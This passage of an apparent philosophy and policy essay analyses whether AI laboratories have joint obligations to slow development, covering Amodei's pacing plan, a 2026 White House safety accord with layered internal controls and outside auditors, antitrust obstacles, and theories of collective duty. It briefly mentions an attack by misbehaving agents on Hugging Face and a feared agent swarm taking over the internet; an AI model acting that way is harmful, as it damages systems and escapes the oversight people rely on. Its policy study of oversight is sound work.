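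In *What We Together Ought to Do*, Dietz argues that when a group has a reason to act, a member may have a reason to do its part only if the others will do theirs. An American laboratory may therefore have little reason to carry out a plan that depends on a Chinese developer's signature, but it can still have a reason to carry out a smaller plan with willing laboratories.

Amodei's proposal involves different parties at each step. Anthropic has committed to the first step, giving outside evaluators continuous access to its work, without waiting for anyone else. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

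Amodei thinks that in the second step, American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he warns that if they slow down more than this, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, goes further and argues that slowing down simply lets adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

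If American and Chinese developers were moving at the same speed and only the American companies slowed down, by a quarter, a six-month American lead would last two years. Amodei's argument therefore limits how much American companies must slow down, but they must still slow down somewhat. It also gives them no reason to refuse measures that hardly affect their speed, such as giving evaluators access.

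Lifland and colleagues question whether Chinese developers would carry on at the same speed. Part of their progress may depend on American models, which they can steal or "distil" by training their own models on the outputs. If American companies built less capable models, there would be less to copy. In the same example, if this slowed Chinese developers to 85% of their former speed, the lead would last five years instead of two. These speeds are invented, and the real effect depends on how much Chinese developers gain from copying.

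The American research lead may also matter less than it seems. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, not being a few months ahead in research. If China spent half its computing power on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for running AI systems in its economy and military. Parrack adds that safety failures have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, so a steadier pace might lose little time. The argument depends on the United States keeping its advantage in chips, and on its companies being able to use it despite competing with each other.

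In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". It isn't clear how a small lead in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. And if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it would be rash to assume the country that built it could control it.

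These critics give good reasons to think that American companies could slow down for longer than Amodei suggests. But they don't show that these companies could, on their own, keep the total risk acceptable. An accident with a rival's AI could still harm a country that is safe from the rival's army.

Suppose three of the five laboratories in the example are American and two are Chinese. If the American laboratories halve their risk and the Chinese ones stay at 0.8%, the total falls from 3.9% to about 2.8%. If weaker American models also reduce each Chinese laboratory's risk to 0.6%, the total is about 2.4%. The American laboratories could get the total under 2% by stopping, but the argument from Chinese competition is that they must not stop.

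If companies in democratic countries only slow down, they still need Chinese developers to join them. An agreement open only to companies in democratic countries excludes the Chinese developers, so their absence doesn't show that they refused. Amodei leaves it to governments to approach the Chinese developers, but American laboratories that cite Chinese competition as a reason to keep going should press their government to do so.

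## How AI developers tried to coordinate in 2026

Competition with China may limit how far American companies can slow down, but they can still talk to each other, and in the second half of 2026 they did so in public and at the White House. By December, six companies had accepted the same safety measures and deadlines, though none of the measures limits the total risk or the speed of AI development.

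### From June to December

In June, Anthropic called for a way for AI developers to slow down collectively. The next month, employees of several laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that 1,386 people had signed by September. It warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI systems could then improve faster than anyone learned to understand or control them. Every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and no tools existed for slowing everyone down together. The statement therefore asked the American government to support international work, including on technical methods and forms of oversight, to "deliberately pace the frontier" once AI does much of the research.

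The employees asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown itself. They addressed the request to the government rather than to their employers, although some of them ran those companies. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, the chief scientist of a smaller developer called Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing mechanisms for slowing down without waiting for the government.

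On September 12, days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since around the summer, mainly because it was helping build its own successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

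"Pacing" in this essay means that companies keep developing AI but take enough time to make their systems safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because AI systems are now capable enough for researchers to learn from the systems' failures.

The first of the plan's three steps would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" to each company. These evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished systems and how it trains them. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working alongside their staff in a similar way. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Parts of this step would need government support for legal reasons. The third step, an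 agreement with authoritarian governments, would be hard to verify.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and called on governments to require it of other companies. According to Berkowitz, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed slower development the same day. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed the remaining obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

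On September 29, Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The first five are AI developers, and Nvidia is best known for supplying the industry's chips.

The signatories agreed that companies building the most capable systems should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

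- **Internal controls** that monitor what a system can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other computers.
- **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of the above and makes sure the company acts on them.

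The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text creates no new legal requirements, but it says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Trump then set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports. The leaders also assigned one member to build a reporting system and commissioned a report on AI risk, but discussed no new laws or rules.

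In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that embedded evaluators had begun working with Anthropic. It also outlined a possible law that would require companies to assess risks, have their systems tested and audited, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace frontier AI development as a whole.

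On December 3, the six companies and the task force agreed on dates for the accord's measures. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to convene its independent board committee, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

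### What binds the companies

The table separates the promises from what the companies and the government had done by early December, since readers could mistake this sequence for steady progress towards a slowdown.

| Promise or proposal | What had happened by early December | What holds anyone to it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | They had started work | Anthropic's public commitment |
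| Common limits on the rate of progress | The accord contained none | Nothing |
| Four layers of control at six companies | Some companies already had several of the practices | Their signatures, but no law or penalty |
| Regular meetings on standards | A meeting on December 3 had set deadlines | Their signatures |
| Outside auditors and board reviews | The deadlines had not yet arrived | A voluntary commitment, with some of it only an aim |
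| A system for reporting incidents to the government | An official had the task of building it | A task force without statutory authority |

The deadlines make the promises easier to check but leave much unspecified. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company must hire an auditor by the end of the year but has no deadline for finishing an audit. Nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls are supposed to monitor.

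Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Even if nobody can enforce it, a public promise usually creates an obligation, at least to the people who rely on it. Meta might have had good reasons to hire an outside auditor before September 29, but now it has also told the public and five other companies that it will, and it owes them an explanation if it doesn't.

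That obligation is narrow because each company promised only to control its own systems. A company that hires an auditor and acts on the findings has kept its word even if the industry becomes more dangerous. The promises also don't establish whether the companies had an obligation to do more before they signed.

### Whether the laboratories can coordinate

Defenders of joint obligations have to show that rival companies can act together, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence that they can. Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, people who had been competing for customers, staff and computing power signed the same document. About two months later, their companies agreed on common dates, so a laboratory can no longer claim that its competitors would never negotiate with it.

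The real companies have met, which is the first step that would enable the five laboratories in the example to act together. They have also started on the last step, arranging ways to check compliance. The accord doesn't ask them to share estimates of the total risk or agree on a ceiling, and they can hardly choose a plan for meeting a ceiling they haven't set.

Their coordination so far has also been fairly easy. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices. A company gives up little by promising to continue what it already does, so its signature is weak evidence that it would accept a limit that delayed its next product.

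For the same reason, meeting the December deadline will be weak evidence. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is reliable, meaning that it would keep a promise to cut its risk. A reliable rival will certainly hire its auditor on time, but an unreliable one probably will too, say with 90% probability, because hiring an auditor is cheap. If the rival meets the deadline, the laboratory's confidence should rise only to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%.

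If the rival had instead kept an expensive promise, such as delaying a major release, the evidence would be much stronger. If an unreliable company had only a 20% chance of keeping that promise, the laboratory's confidence would rise to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. In the version of the two-laboratory game where trust could solve the problem, cutting became the better choice once confidence reached about 71%. With these invented figures, keeping one expensive promise could take the laboratories past that level, while hiring auditors would leave them well short of it.

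A missed deadline would be more informative. A company that can't hire an auditor by the end of December, after promising to in front of the president and its main competitors, gives the others good reason to doubt any larger promise.

The government's role makes the record harder to interpret. The companies signed at a White House meeting and set their deadlines with a government task force, which may show only that they can coordinate when the president invites them. But if they needed someone to convene them, they could have asked the government to do it, which Kahn considers one way to meet a duty to get organized. The employees who signed the July statement had asked the government for something much more ambitious.

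Amodei describes a way for AI companies to coordinate without meeting. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and thinks people underestimate how strong the effect is.

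This fits Collins's idea of acting on others so that they respond to their own reasons, although the only evidence for it here comes from a chief executive whose company benefits from the story. It should work better for some measures than for others. Employees may prefer a company with outside evaluators, and a competitor can add evaluators without falling behind. But a competitor that slows down may lose customers, and gaining recruits who admire the decision might not make up for that loss.

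### Who made an offer, and who agreed with one

Anthropic has the strongest claim to have met the duty to initiate, though only partly. It raised the subject in June, and its chief executive published a plan in September and a more detailed one in November. It also gave outside evaluators access without waiting for its rivals, which removes one of their excuses for refusing.

Some steps that a serious attempt would include are still missing or only partly done. Amodei warned that a swarm could take over the internet within a year but gave no probability, so rivals can't compare the warning with their own estimates. The outline of the second step calls for limits on the rate of progress without giving a figure, and a law with five principles would have to pass Congress, so it isn't an agreement that five companies could sign next week. Anthropic's safety policy includes conditional commitments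 about delaying its systems, but Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions are met. The simplest offer would have been to observe a stated limit as soon as named rivals signed the same one, and it would have tested everyone's intentions better.

Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed slower development. Their endorsements had some value. Collins thinks people who could do more good together should signal that they are willing to cooperate, and after September 12 no leading laboratory could assume that its rivals opposed slowing down. But a chief executive can call for a slower industry without committing the company to any change.

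Once one company has made a proposal, the other laboratories have a duty to answer it by accepting it, explaining what is wrong with it or offering an alternative. Their signatures on the accord are a partial answer. Amodei describes the accord as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the general aim is similar. But an auditor that a company hires to assess its controls may see much less than a team with an employee's access to the whole training process. A company could therefore satisfy the accord without accepting the first step of Amodei's plan, let alone the second.

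Altman also announced that OpenAI would delay selling its shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reports. That might ease the pressure on the company to grow. On the same day, however, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who will also expect a return. It also released a range of products that day designed to make AI more independent. The delay is better evidence of concern than an endorsement, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to slowing down.

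The 1,386 employees who signed the statement are harder to classify, because they were among the first to raise the subject but couldn't commit their companies by signing. Schulman said he signed because the statement helped create "common knowledge" that such mechanisms might be needed. This is close to what Schmid calls joint attention, in which people are aware of a problem together and not just separately. The chief scientists among the signatories also had other ways to influence their employers. The statement makes it harder for any of those companies to claim that it didn't know, but each company still has its own duty to make an offer.

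### Sacks's challenge

Sacks's challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic is partly fair, because neither needs anyone's permission to delay its own systems. Huamani and Chan also argue that the leading companies could, in theory, slow down at any time. If a company says the industry is moving dangerously fast but can't name anything it has postponed as a result, outsiders may reasonably doubt how strongly it believes this.

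The challenge also shows a problem with waiting for legislation. A government that opposes new rules may not pass any for years, and developers could use waiting for the government as an excuse as easily as waiting for their rivals.

But a laboratory that can slow down without the government may still need the other laboratories to slow down too. If OpenAI and Anthropic were two of the five in the example and both stopped completely, the total risk would fall from 3.9% to 2.4%, which is still above the ceiling. Their customers might then move to the remaining three. The July statement described this problem before Sacks issued the challenge, so a company that raises it now is not necessarily making an excuse.

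OpenAI and Anthropic also have an option that the challenge leaves out. Each could publish a conditional commitment, naming a limit and the companies that would have to accept it. This wouldn't require a new law to force anyone to sign, and neither company would lose much if the others refused. Antitrust law might not allow such an agreement, and Amodei expects some kinds of coordination to need government support for that reason. But the companies could at least write down the terms and ask the government whether they may sign them.

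Sacks seemed much more satisfied after September 29, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who had signed the same document, called it only "a start". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also described it as a start and as an accord that the whole industry could reach, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). If the companies think this is only a start, they still need to decide what comes next and how to decide it.

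### From a combination to a coalition

Before the summer, the laboratories were probably what Collins calls a combination with respect to the total risk, not a coalition ready to work towards a shared goal. They may all have wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but none had much reason to think the others would help.

The six companies have now become a coalition for some purposes. All six have said in the same document that they want working controls and outside checks, so each knows that the others have at least publicly accepted this goal. They have also agreed to meet and set standards, which shows some readiness to work together on it. According to Collins, members of a coalition should presume that the others will do their parts. Google should therefore prepare its controls on the assumption that OpenAI is preparing its own, and should hire an auditor without waiting for OpenAI to hire one.

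The case is weaker for slowing down. Several leaders have said they want it, but they may want different things. One might want a few more weeks of testing, another a legal limit on how far AI may improve itself, and a third might mainly want a competitor to slow down. Amodei, the most active supporter of pacing, still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", so he shares only part of the goal of those who want a full stop. Trump's terms for the companies, in Basu's summary, were to "press ahead, project optimism" and police themselves.

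A leading chief executive's claim that stopping is "infeasible" deserves some caution, because whether the companies could stop depends partly on what their leaders are willing to do. Wringe objected to letting people reduce a group's obligations by spreading pessimism. However, Amodei has other grounds for the claim, including the fear that authoritarian states would carry on, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

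The laboratories are therefore a coalition for setting up safety controls, and a company can rely on the others when it hires an auditor. They are still mostly a combination for limiting the total risk, so a company considering slowing down has to work out what the others will actually do.

### Whether the group is still unorganized

If the accord gave the companies a common way of making decisions, it made them a group agent, and even Collins could accept that the group had obligations of its own. Whether it did so depends on how much organization a group agent needs.

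Under Collins's definition, even friends choosing a place for lunch can be a collective if they are committed to what the group decides. The meeting of December 3 looks a little like this. Representatives of six companies talked with government officials and left with a list of dates that applied to all of them. One could argue that they formed a collective that afternoon for the narrow purpose of setting up auditors and controls.

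It is doubtful, however, that the accord meets the condition about commitment. The companies agreed on what each will do, or aim to do, inside its own business, but they didn't agree to accept whatever the group decides at its next meeting. Suppose that in January five of the companies want every auditor to publish its findings and Meta objects. Under majority rule Meta would have to comply, and under a unanimity rule the proposal would fail. The accord's main terms don't specify which rule applies, which is the same gap that Petersson found in Tännsjö's attempt to treat any set of people as an agent. Meta would presumably not comply.

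Erskine's test is stricter because it requires a procedure that could commit every member. States in a coalition of the willing may share a purpose and meet often, but each can still refuse the next request or leave. The six companies are in roughly the same position, so by her standard they are still an unorganized group, even though they know each other much better than before.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. An organization with members, voting rules and penalties would be a group agent on almost any account, so people could say that the organization itself, and not only its members, had failed in its duty. Faisal also reports that the task force and the companies will now send messages to each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an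 existing industry body. That would make communication easier, but it wouldn't let anyone decide for the group.

The government could end up making the decisions. If the task force proposes dates and each company accepts them, the companies may coordinate quite well without ever becoming a group that can decide for itself. This might be just as good for the public, but it would depend on how long the government stayed interested, and the task force's charter runs only to February.

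### What members and potential members owe

Erskine thinks the members of an informal coalition still have duties, even though the coalition itself can't bear them. What an agent owes depends partly on what it can do, and members acting together can do things that none of them could do alone, so joining a coalition can increase each member's obligations. A state that could not have stopped a massacre alone may have a duty to contribute once others are ready to act with it. Erskine also thinks the potential members of such a coalition can have a duty to help form it when nobody else can protect the people in danger.

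Until September 29, the six companies were potential members in this sense. They owed a reasonable effort to start a coalition, and the public record of that effort is much longer for Anthropic than for the others.

Every signatory of the accord now belongs to a group that meets regularly to discuss safety standards, so it can propose that the group discuss the total risk or the pace of development. In the spring, a laboratory could perhaps have said that it had no suitable occasion to raise these subjects, but it no longer has that excuse. The duty to raise them applies to Nvidia as well as the developers. If the developers agreed on a limit, a chip supplier could help by refusing, where the law allows, to sell to a company that broke it.

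Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, and Schulman of Thinking Machines signed the July statement, but their companies are not among the accord's six signatories. Neither are Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers. Any of these companies that builds highly capable systems has a duty to help form or extend the coalition if it can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. A company doesn't escape this duty by being unwilling, so the phrase "coalition of the willing" is a little misleading. The signatories should make it easy for others to join and shouldn't assume that only the companies at one White House meeting are responsible.

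Governments have made slight progress towards coordinating. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would let the two governments talk about an accident while it is happening, which any larger agreement would need at a minimum, though it wouldn't limit how much risk anyone takes.

### Total risk and speed

The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Few people would disagree, but this statement has the same limitation as the 1% rule that all five laboratories in the example followed.

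All five companies could adopt the accord's four layers, with controls that work as intended, independent auditors who confirm this, and boards that read the auditors' reports. If each company still added a 0.8% chance of catastrophe, the total would be 3.9%, even though each auditor could truthfully report that the company they examined was within its limit.

The measures could reduce the total risk indirectly, because auditors may find problems that the companies then fix. If this cut each company's risk from 0.8% to 0.6%, the total would fall to about 3%. To get the total under 2%, the audits would have to halve the risk at every company. That is possible, but it would be a lot for a voluntary document of one or two pages to achieve, and none of the signatories promised it.

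The accord also does not limit the rate of progress, and faster progress can cancel the benefit of better controls. If a laboratory halves the risk from each new system but releases twice as many in the same five years, the total risk it adds is still about 0.8%. Better controls might encourage this by making a company confident enough to move faster.

A modest addition would make the accord much more useful. The auditors could report each company's risk on a common scale, and someone the companies trust could add up the results and publish only the total. For the first time, the companies would have a shared figure to argue about, and each could compare its own share with the total. The estimates would be rough, and they wouldn't settle what the ceiling should be. As the accord stands, the companies may end up with six sets of internal standards that nobody can combine, much like the safety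 thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compared.

If Amodei's September warning was right, a swarm of agents able to take over the internet could arrive between March and September 2027. If the companies meet their deadlines, by the end of January each will have hired an auditor and written minimum standards, and its board committee may have met once. They have not agreed on a deadline for any auditor to finish an audit.

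## Whether competitors may agree to slow down

The accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development. The six companies may not be free to add one, because an agreement between competitors to slow down could be illegal in the United States. Someone could therefore object that the companies can't be obliged to agree on a limit, because nobody can be obliged to break the law.

### What antitrust law forbids

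Antitrust law protects competition between businesses. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that restrain trade, but courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements are almost always unreasonable, such as a promise between rivals to charge the same price or produce less. Courts condemn these "naked restraints" without studying their effects. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it.

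An agreement among AI companies to slow development looks a lot like an agreement to produce less. Customers can switch to a competitor with better products if one company slows down, but they have to wait if all the leading companies slow down together.

The companies would answer that their motive was safety. The Supreme Court considered a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prevented engineers from competing on price by barring them from discussing fees until a customer had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and badly designed structures that would endanger the public.

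The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that Congress had already chosen competition, so judges may consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but not whether competition is good. An industry that thinks it needs different treatment should ask Congress for an exemption.

The argument for slowing AI down together is very similar. Karpf quotes Amodei as writing that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute. If so, competition is part of the danger, as the engineers said. Under the 1978 decision, this argument probably would not justify an agreement to slow down in court, even if it were true.

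The laboratories could point out that the engineers stopped competing on price altogether, whereas companies under a speed limit could still compete on price, reliability and service. They could also argue that a particular safety standard benefits competition by making AI products better or easier to compare. But this argument is weaker for catastrophic risk, which mostly endangers people who aren't the company's customers.

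### Which kinds of coordination are risky

Some forms of coordination carry much less legal risk than others. The table ranks them roughly, and a real agreement could rank higher or lower depending on its details.

| What the laboratories might do | Legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down by separate decisions | Very low | The Sherman Act's ban on restraints applies to agreements |
| Ask the government together for a law | Very low | The law protects joint lobbying |
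| Share safety findings | Low | It helps everyone, unless the companies also reveal prices or product plans |
| Adopt common safety standards | Moderate | Standards can improve products, but can also shut out competitors |
| Agree on a common speed limit | High | It restricts what customers can get |

Sharing findings is fairly safe if companies are careful about what they include. A laboratory can warn its rivals that criminals have found a way around a common safeguard. It should not add that it will therefore postpone its next model until March, because rivals could use that information to slow down too. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that the department wanted America to be a giant in AI but also wanted to prevent unlawful information-sharing and collaboration.

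Common standards are riskier because the companies that write them can design them to suit themselves. A leading laboratory could easily afford a $20 million test that might keep a start-up out of the market. The White House accord mostly belongs in this category. The president's involvement probably makes a government lawsuit less likely, but it doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defense that federal officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it.

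The conditional commitment in the five-laboratory example falls between a standard and a speed limit. It limits each company's risk to 0.4%, so a company that made its systems safer could comply without slowing down. If the only way to comply were to release fewer systems, a court might well treat the commitment as an agreement to restrict output.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Amodei raised the legal problem in the September essay that proposed pacing. He wrote that the government would not need to take part in talks between laboratories but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman disagreed that the companies had to wait. He welcomed consistent federal safety rules but said that OpenAI could begin without an antitrust exemption or new legislation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made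 illegal agreement* (2026).

Altman and Amodei were partly talking about different measures. Huamani and Chan report that Altman also said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators continuous access. A company can do that by itself, but the common limits on the rate of progress that Amodei also wanted require an agreement. Altman is right that the companies could start without an exemption, but they probably couldn't agree on such limits without one.

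Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The FTC is one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, but Ferguson was expressing a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he thought regulation would keep new competitors out, while the exemption would let the existing companies stop competing with each other.

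The administration has also called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A "moat" is whatever protects a company from competitors. The companies made the request to both Congress and regulators. Law360 describes it as a request for a broad exemption, although Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow one.

Some people in Congress were more sympathetic. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies earlier in negotiations over the annual defence bill. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) had supported a proposed bill as a way to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Both efforts began before Amodei's essay, so the legal worry wasn't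 just an excuse the companies thought of in September.

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through Amodei's essay and the other leaders' same-day endorsements. They say a slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

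The plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement. American courts don't infer one just because competitors behave alike, and similar statements on the same day seem to be even weaker grounds. But a public invitation followed by public acceptances could count as evidence. The companies' most obvious defence is that they promised each other nothing, and critics who doubt that the companies are serious about slowing down make a similar point.

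The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could kill everyone if the most powerful companies control safety through "private self-serving agreements". But the suit has to be based on a loss the subscribers suffered as customers, so it concerns the quality of chatbots. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, as Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) explains.

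The suit gives the laboratories reason for caution whether or not it succeeds. The plaintiffs filed it six days after an essay and some social media posts, and a signed agreement to slow down would give other plaintiffs much better evidence.

### What antitrust experts recommended

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities should get special legal protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the antitrust agencies to give companies guidance.

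One opponent said that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another thought that Congress would probably write a bad exemption, and a third suggested that a standard-setting organization could address safety within existing law. One favoured regulating AI in advance, because the major developers had already shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public.

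One expert worried that even trying to handle safety agreements under existing law would invite agencies and judges to weigh lost competition against other benefits. The 1978 Professional Engineers decision arguably prevents such weighing, and antitrust agencies have no special knowledge of AI safety. If they accepted safety as a justification, other industries would soon ask them to accept other social goals. The expert still wanted agency guidance, which is easier to change than a law.

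The experts' preference for guidance makes sense for information-sharing and standards, but guidance is less helpful for an agreement to slow down. An agency can tell companies how it reads the law, but it can't make a naked restraint lawful. If the 1978 decision rules out the safety defence, companies that want to agree to slow down would have to ask Congress to allow it, as the Court told the engineers to do.

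In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing legal routes allow more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. A laboratory that cites antitrust law when refusing even to share safety findings is probably being too cautious or using the law as an excuse.

### Whether illegality cancels the obligation

The laboratories could sign an agreement even if it were illegal, so the principle that nobody has an obligation they can't meet does not release them. But they have a strong moral reason to obey the law, and breaking it could be very expensive, since people who win a private antitrust suit can recover three times their losses.

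The danger of a catastrophe might justify breaking the law in an extreme case, as an emergency can justify trespassing. But this would be hard to defend while the laboratories still had lawful ways to reduce the risk. They would also be judging for themselves that there was an emergency, and they might profit from the agreement that the emergency was meant to excuse.

The objection wrongly treats a ban on one way of meeting an obligation as a release from the obligation. Suppose someone owns a historic building with a wall that may fall on passers-by, and the law forbids demolishing it without a permit. The owner shouldn't knock it down tonight but can't ignore the danger either, and so should prop up the wall, close the pavement and apply for the permit.

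In the same way, the five laboratories could each cut their risk to 0.4% by separate decisions, and the total would fall to just under 2% without any agreement. The law only takes away their best protection against being the only one to cut. A laboratory without assurance from its rivals has a better excuse for not cutting. But on Aas's account of readiness, it has that excuse only if it is willing to remove obstacles to joint action where that isn't too much to ask. Here the obstacle is legal, so the laboratory should ask the government to remove it.

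It could do this in three ways:

- **Ask an agency for its opinion.** The Justice Department can issue a "business review letter", which says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan that a company has described to it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. This needs no new law, but a favourable letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers.
- **Ask Congress for an exemption.** This could protect the companies from private suits too, but it would leave them to set the limit themselves.
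- **Ask for a law that sets the limit.** The companies would not need to agree on anything, and a rival that refused to cooperate would have to comply as well. This is probably the slowest way.

The laboratories can pursue the third option together by asking Congress to limit how fast they develop AI, even though the Sherman Act may forbid them from agreeing on a limit themselves. In 1961, in a dispute between railroads and trucking companies, the Supreme Court held that competitors do not break the Act by jointly seeking legislation, even if the legislation would hurt other businesses.

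A laboratory that cites antitrust law as its reason for not coordinating should therefore be able to show what it asked the government to allow. If the government refuses, the laboratory has a good excuse for not signing an agreement, but still no excuse for ignoring the cuts it could make by itself.

### Wringe on building institutions

Wringe gives a more general argument for a duty to seek regulation. Its two principles concern "stringent" obligations, meaning those a group can't neglect without causing many serious violations of basic rights. Basic rights are those people need for any other rights to be of use to them.

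The first principle applies when a group has a stringent obligation that only organized action can meet, and such action is unlikely to happen spontaneously. Each member must then do what it can to promote forms of organization that would let the group meet the obligation. Under the second principle, once the group has a suitable form of organization, each member has a pro tanto duty to do what is necessary for the group to meet the obligation.

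Wringe derives the first principle from the idea that members have duties to do their parts in whatever would fulfil the group's obligation:

1. If a group has an obligation, some combination of its members' actions would meet it.
2. If spontaneous action won't do, every realistic combination includes getting organized.
3. Getting organized takes work by the members, because organization doesn't appear from nowhere.
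4. So each member has a pro tanto duty to help the group get organized.

The laboratories' obligation may not be stringent in Wringe's sense. A catastrophe would violate basic rights on an enormous scale, but exceeding the ceiling only makes one more likely. If people have a right not to face more than a certain risk, as in the version of Wringe's rights argument adapted to AI, then exceeding the ceiling violates everyone's right even if no catastrophe follows. Even without such a right, Wringe thinks the reasoning applies to less stringent obligations and produces weaker duties. But a duty to help prevent billions of deaths is unlikely to be very weak.

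Wringe mainly has the whole of humanity in mind, and nothing outside humanity could organize it. Other groups can be organized by outsiders, as might have happened to the defeated Germans in 1945, but Wringe thinks outsiders will seldom impose the form that a group needs. The laboratories are in a better position because a government already has authority over most of them and they can tell it what they need. For them, promoting organization can mean asking the government to organize them.

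Wringe also allows for several institutions, so the laboratories wouldn't need to create a single body with power over all of AI. A regulator could set the limit, independent assessors could estimate each company's risk, and governments could negotiate with China.

One objection is that a duty to organize might lead people to create oppressive institutions. Wringe finds this fear hard to justify, because it requires believing both that only an oppressive institution could meet the obligation and that such an institution wouldn't itself cause large violations of basic rights, which people would then be obliged to resist.

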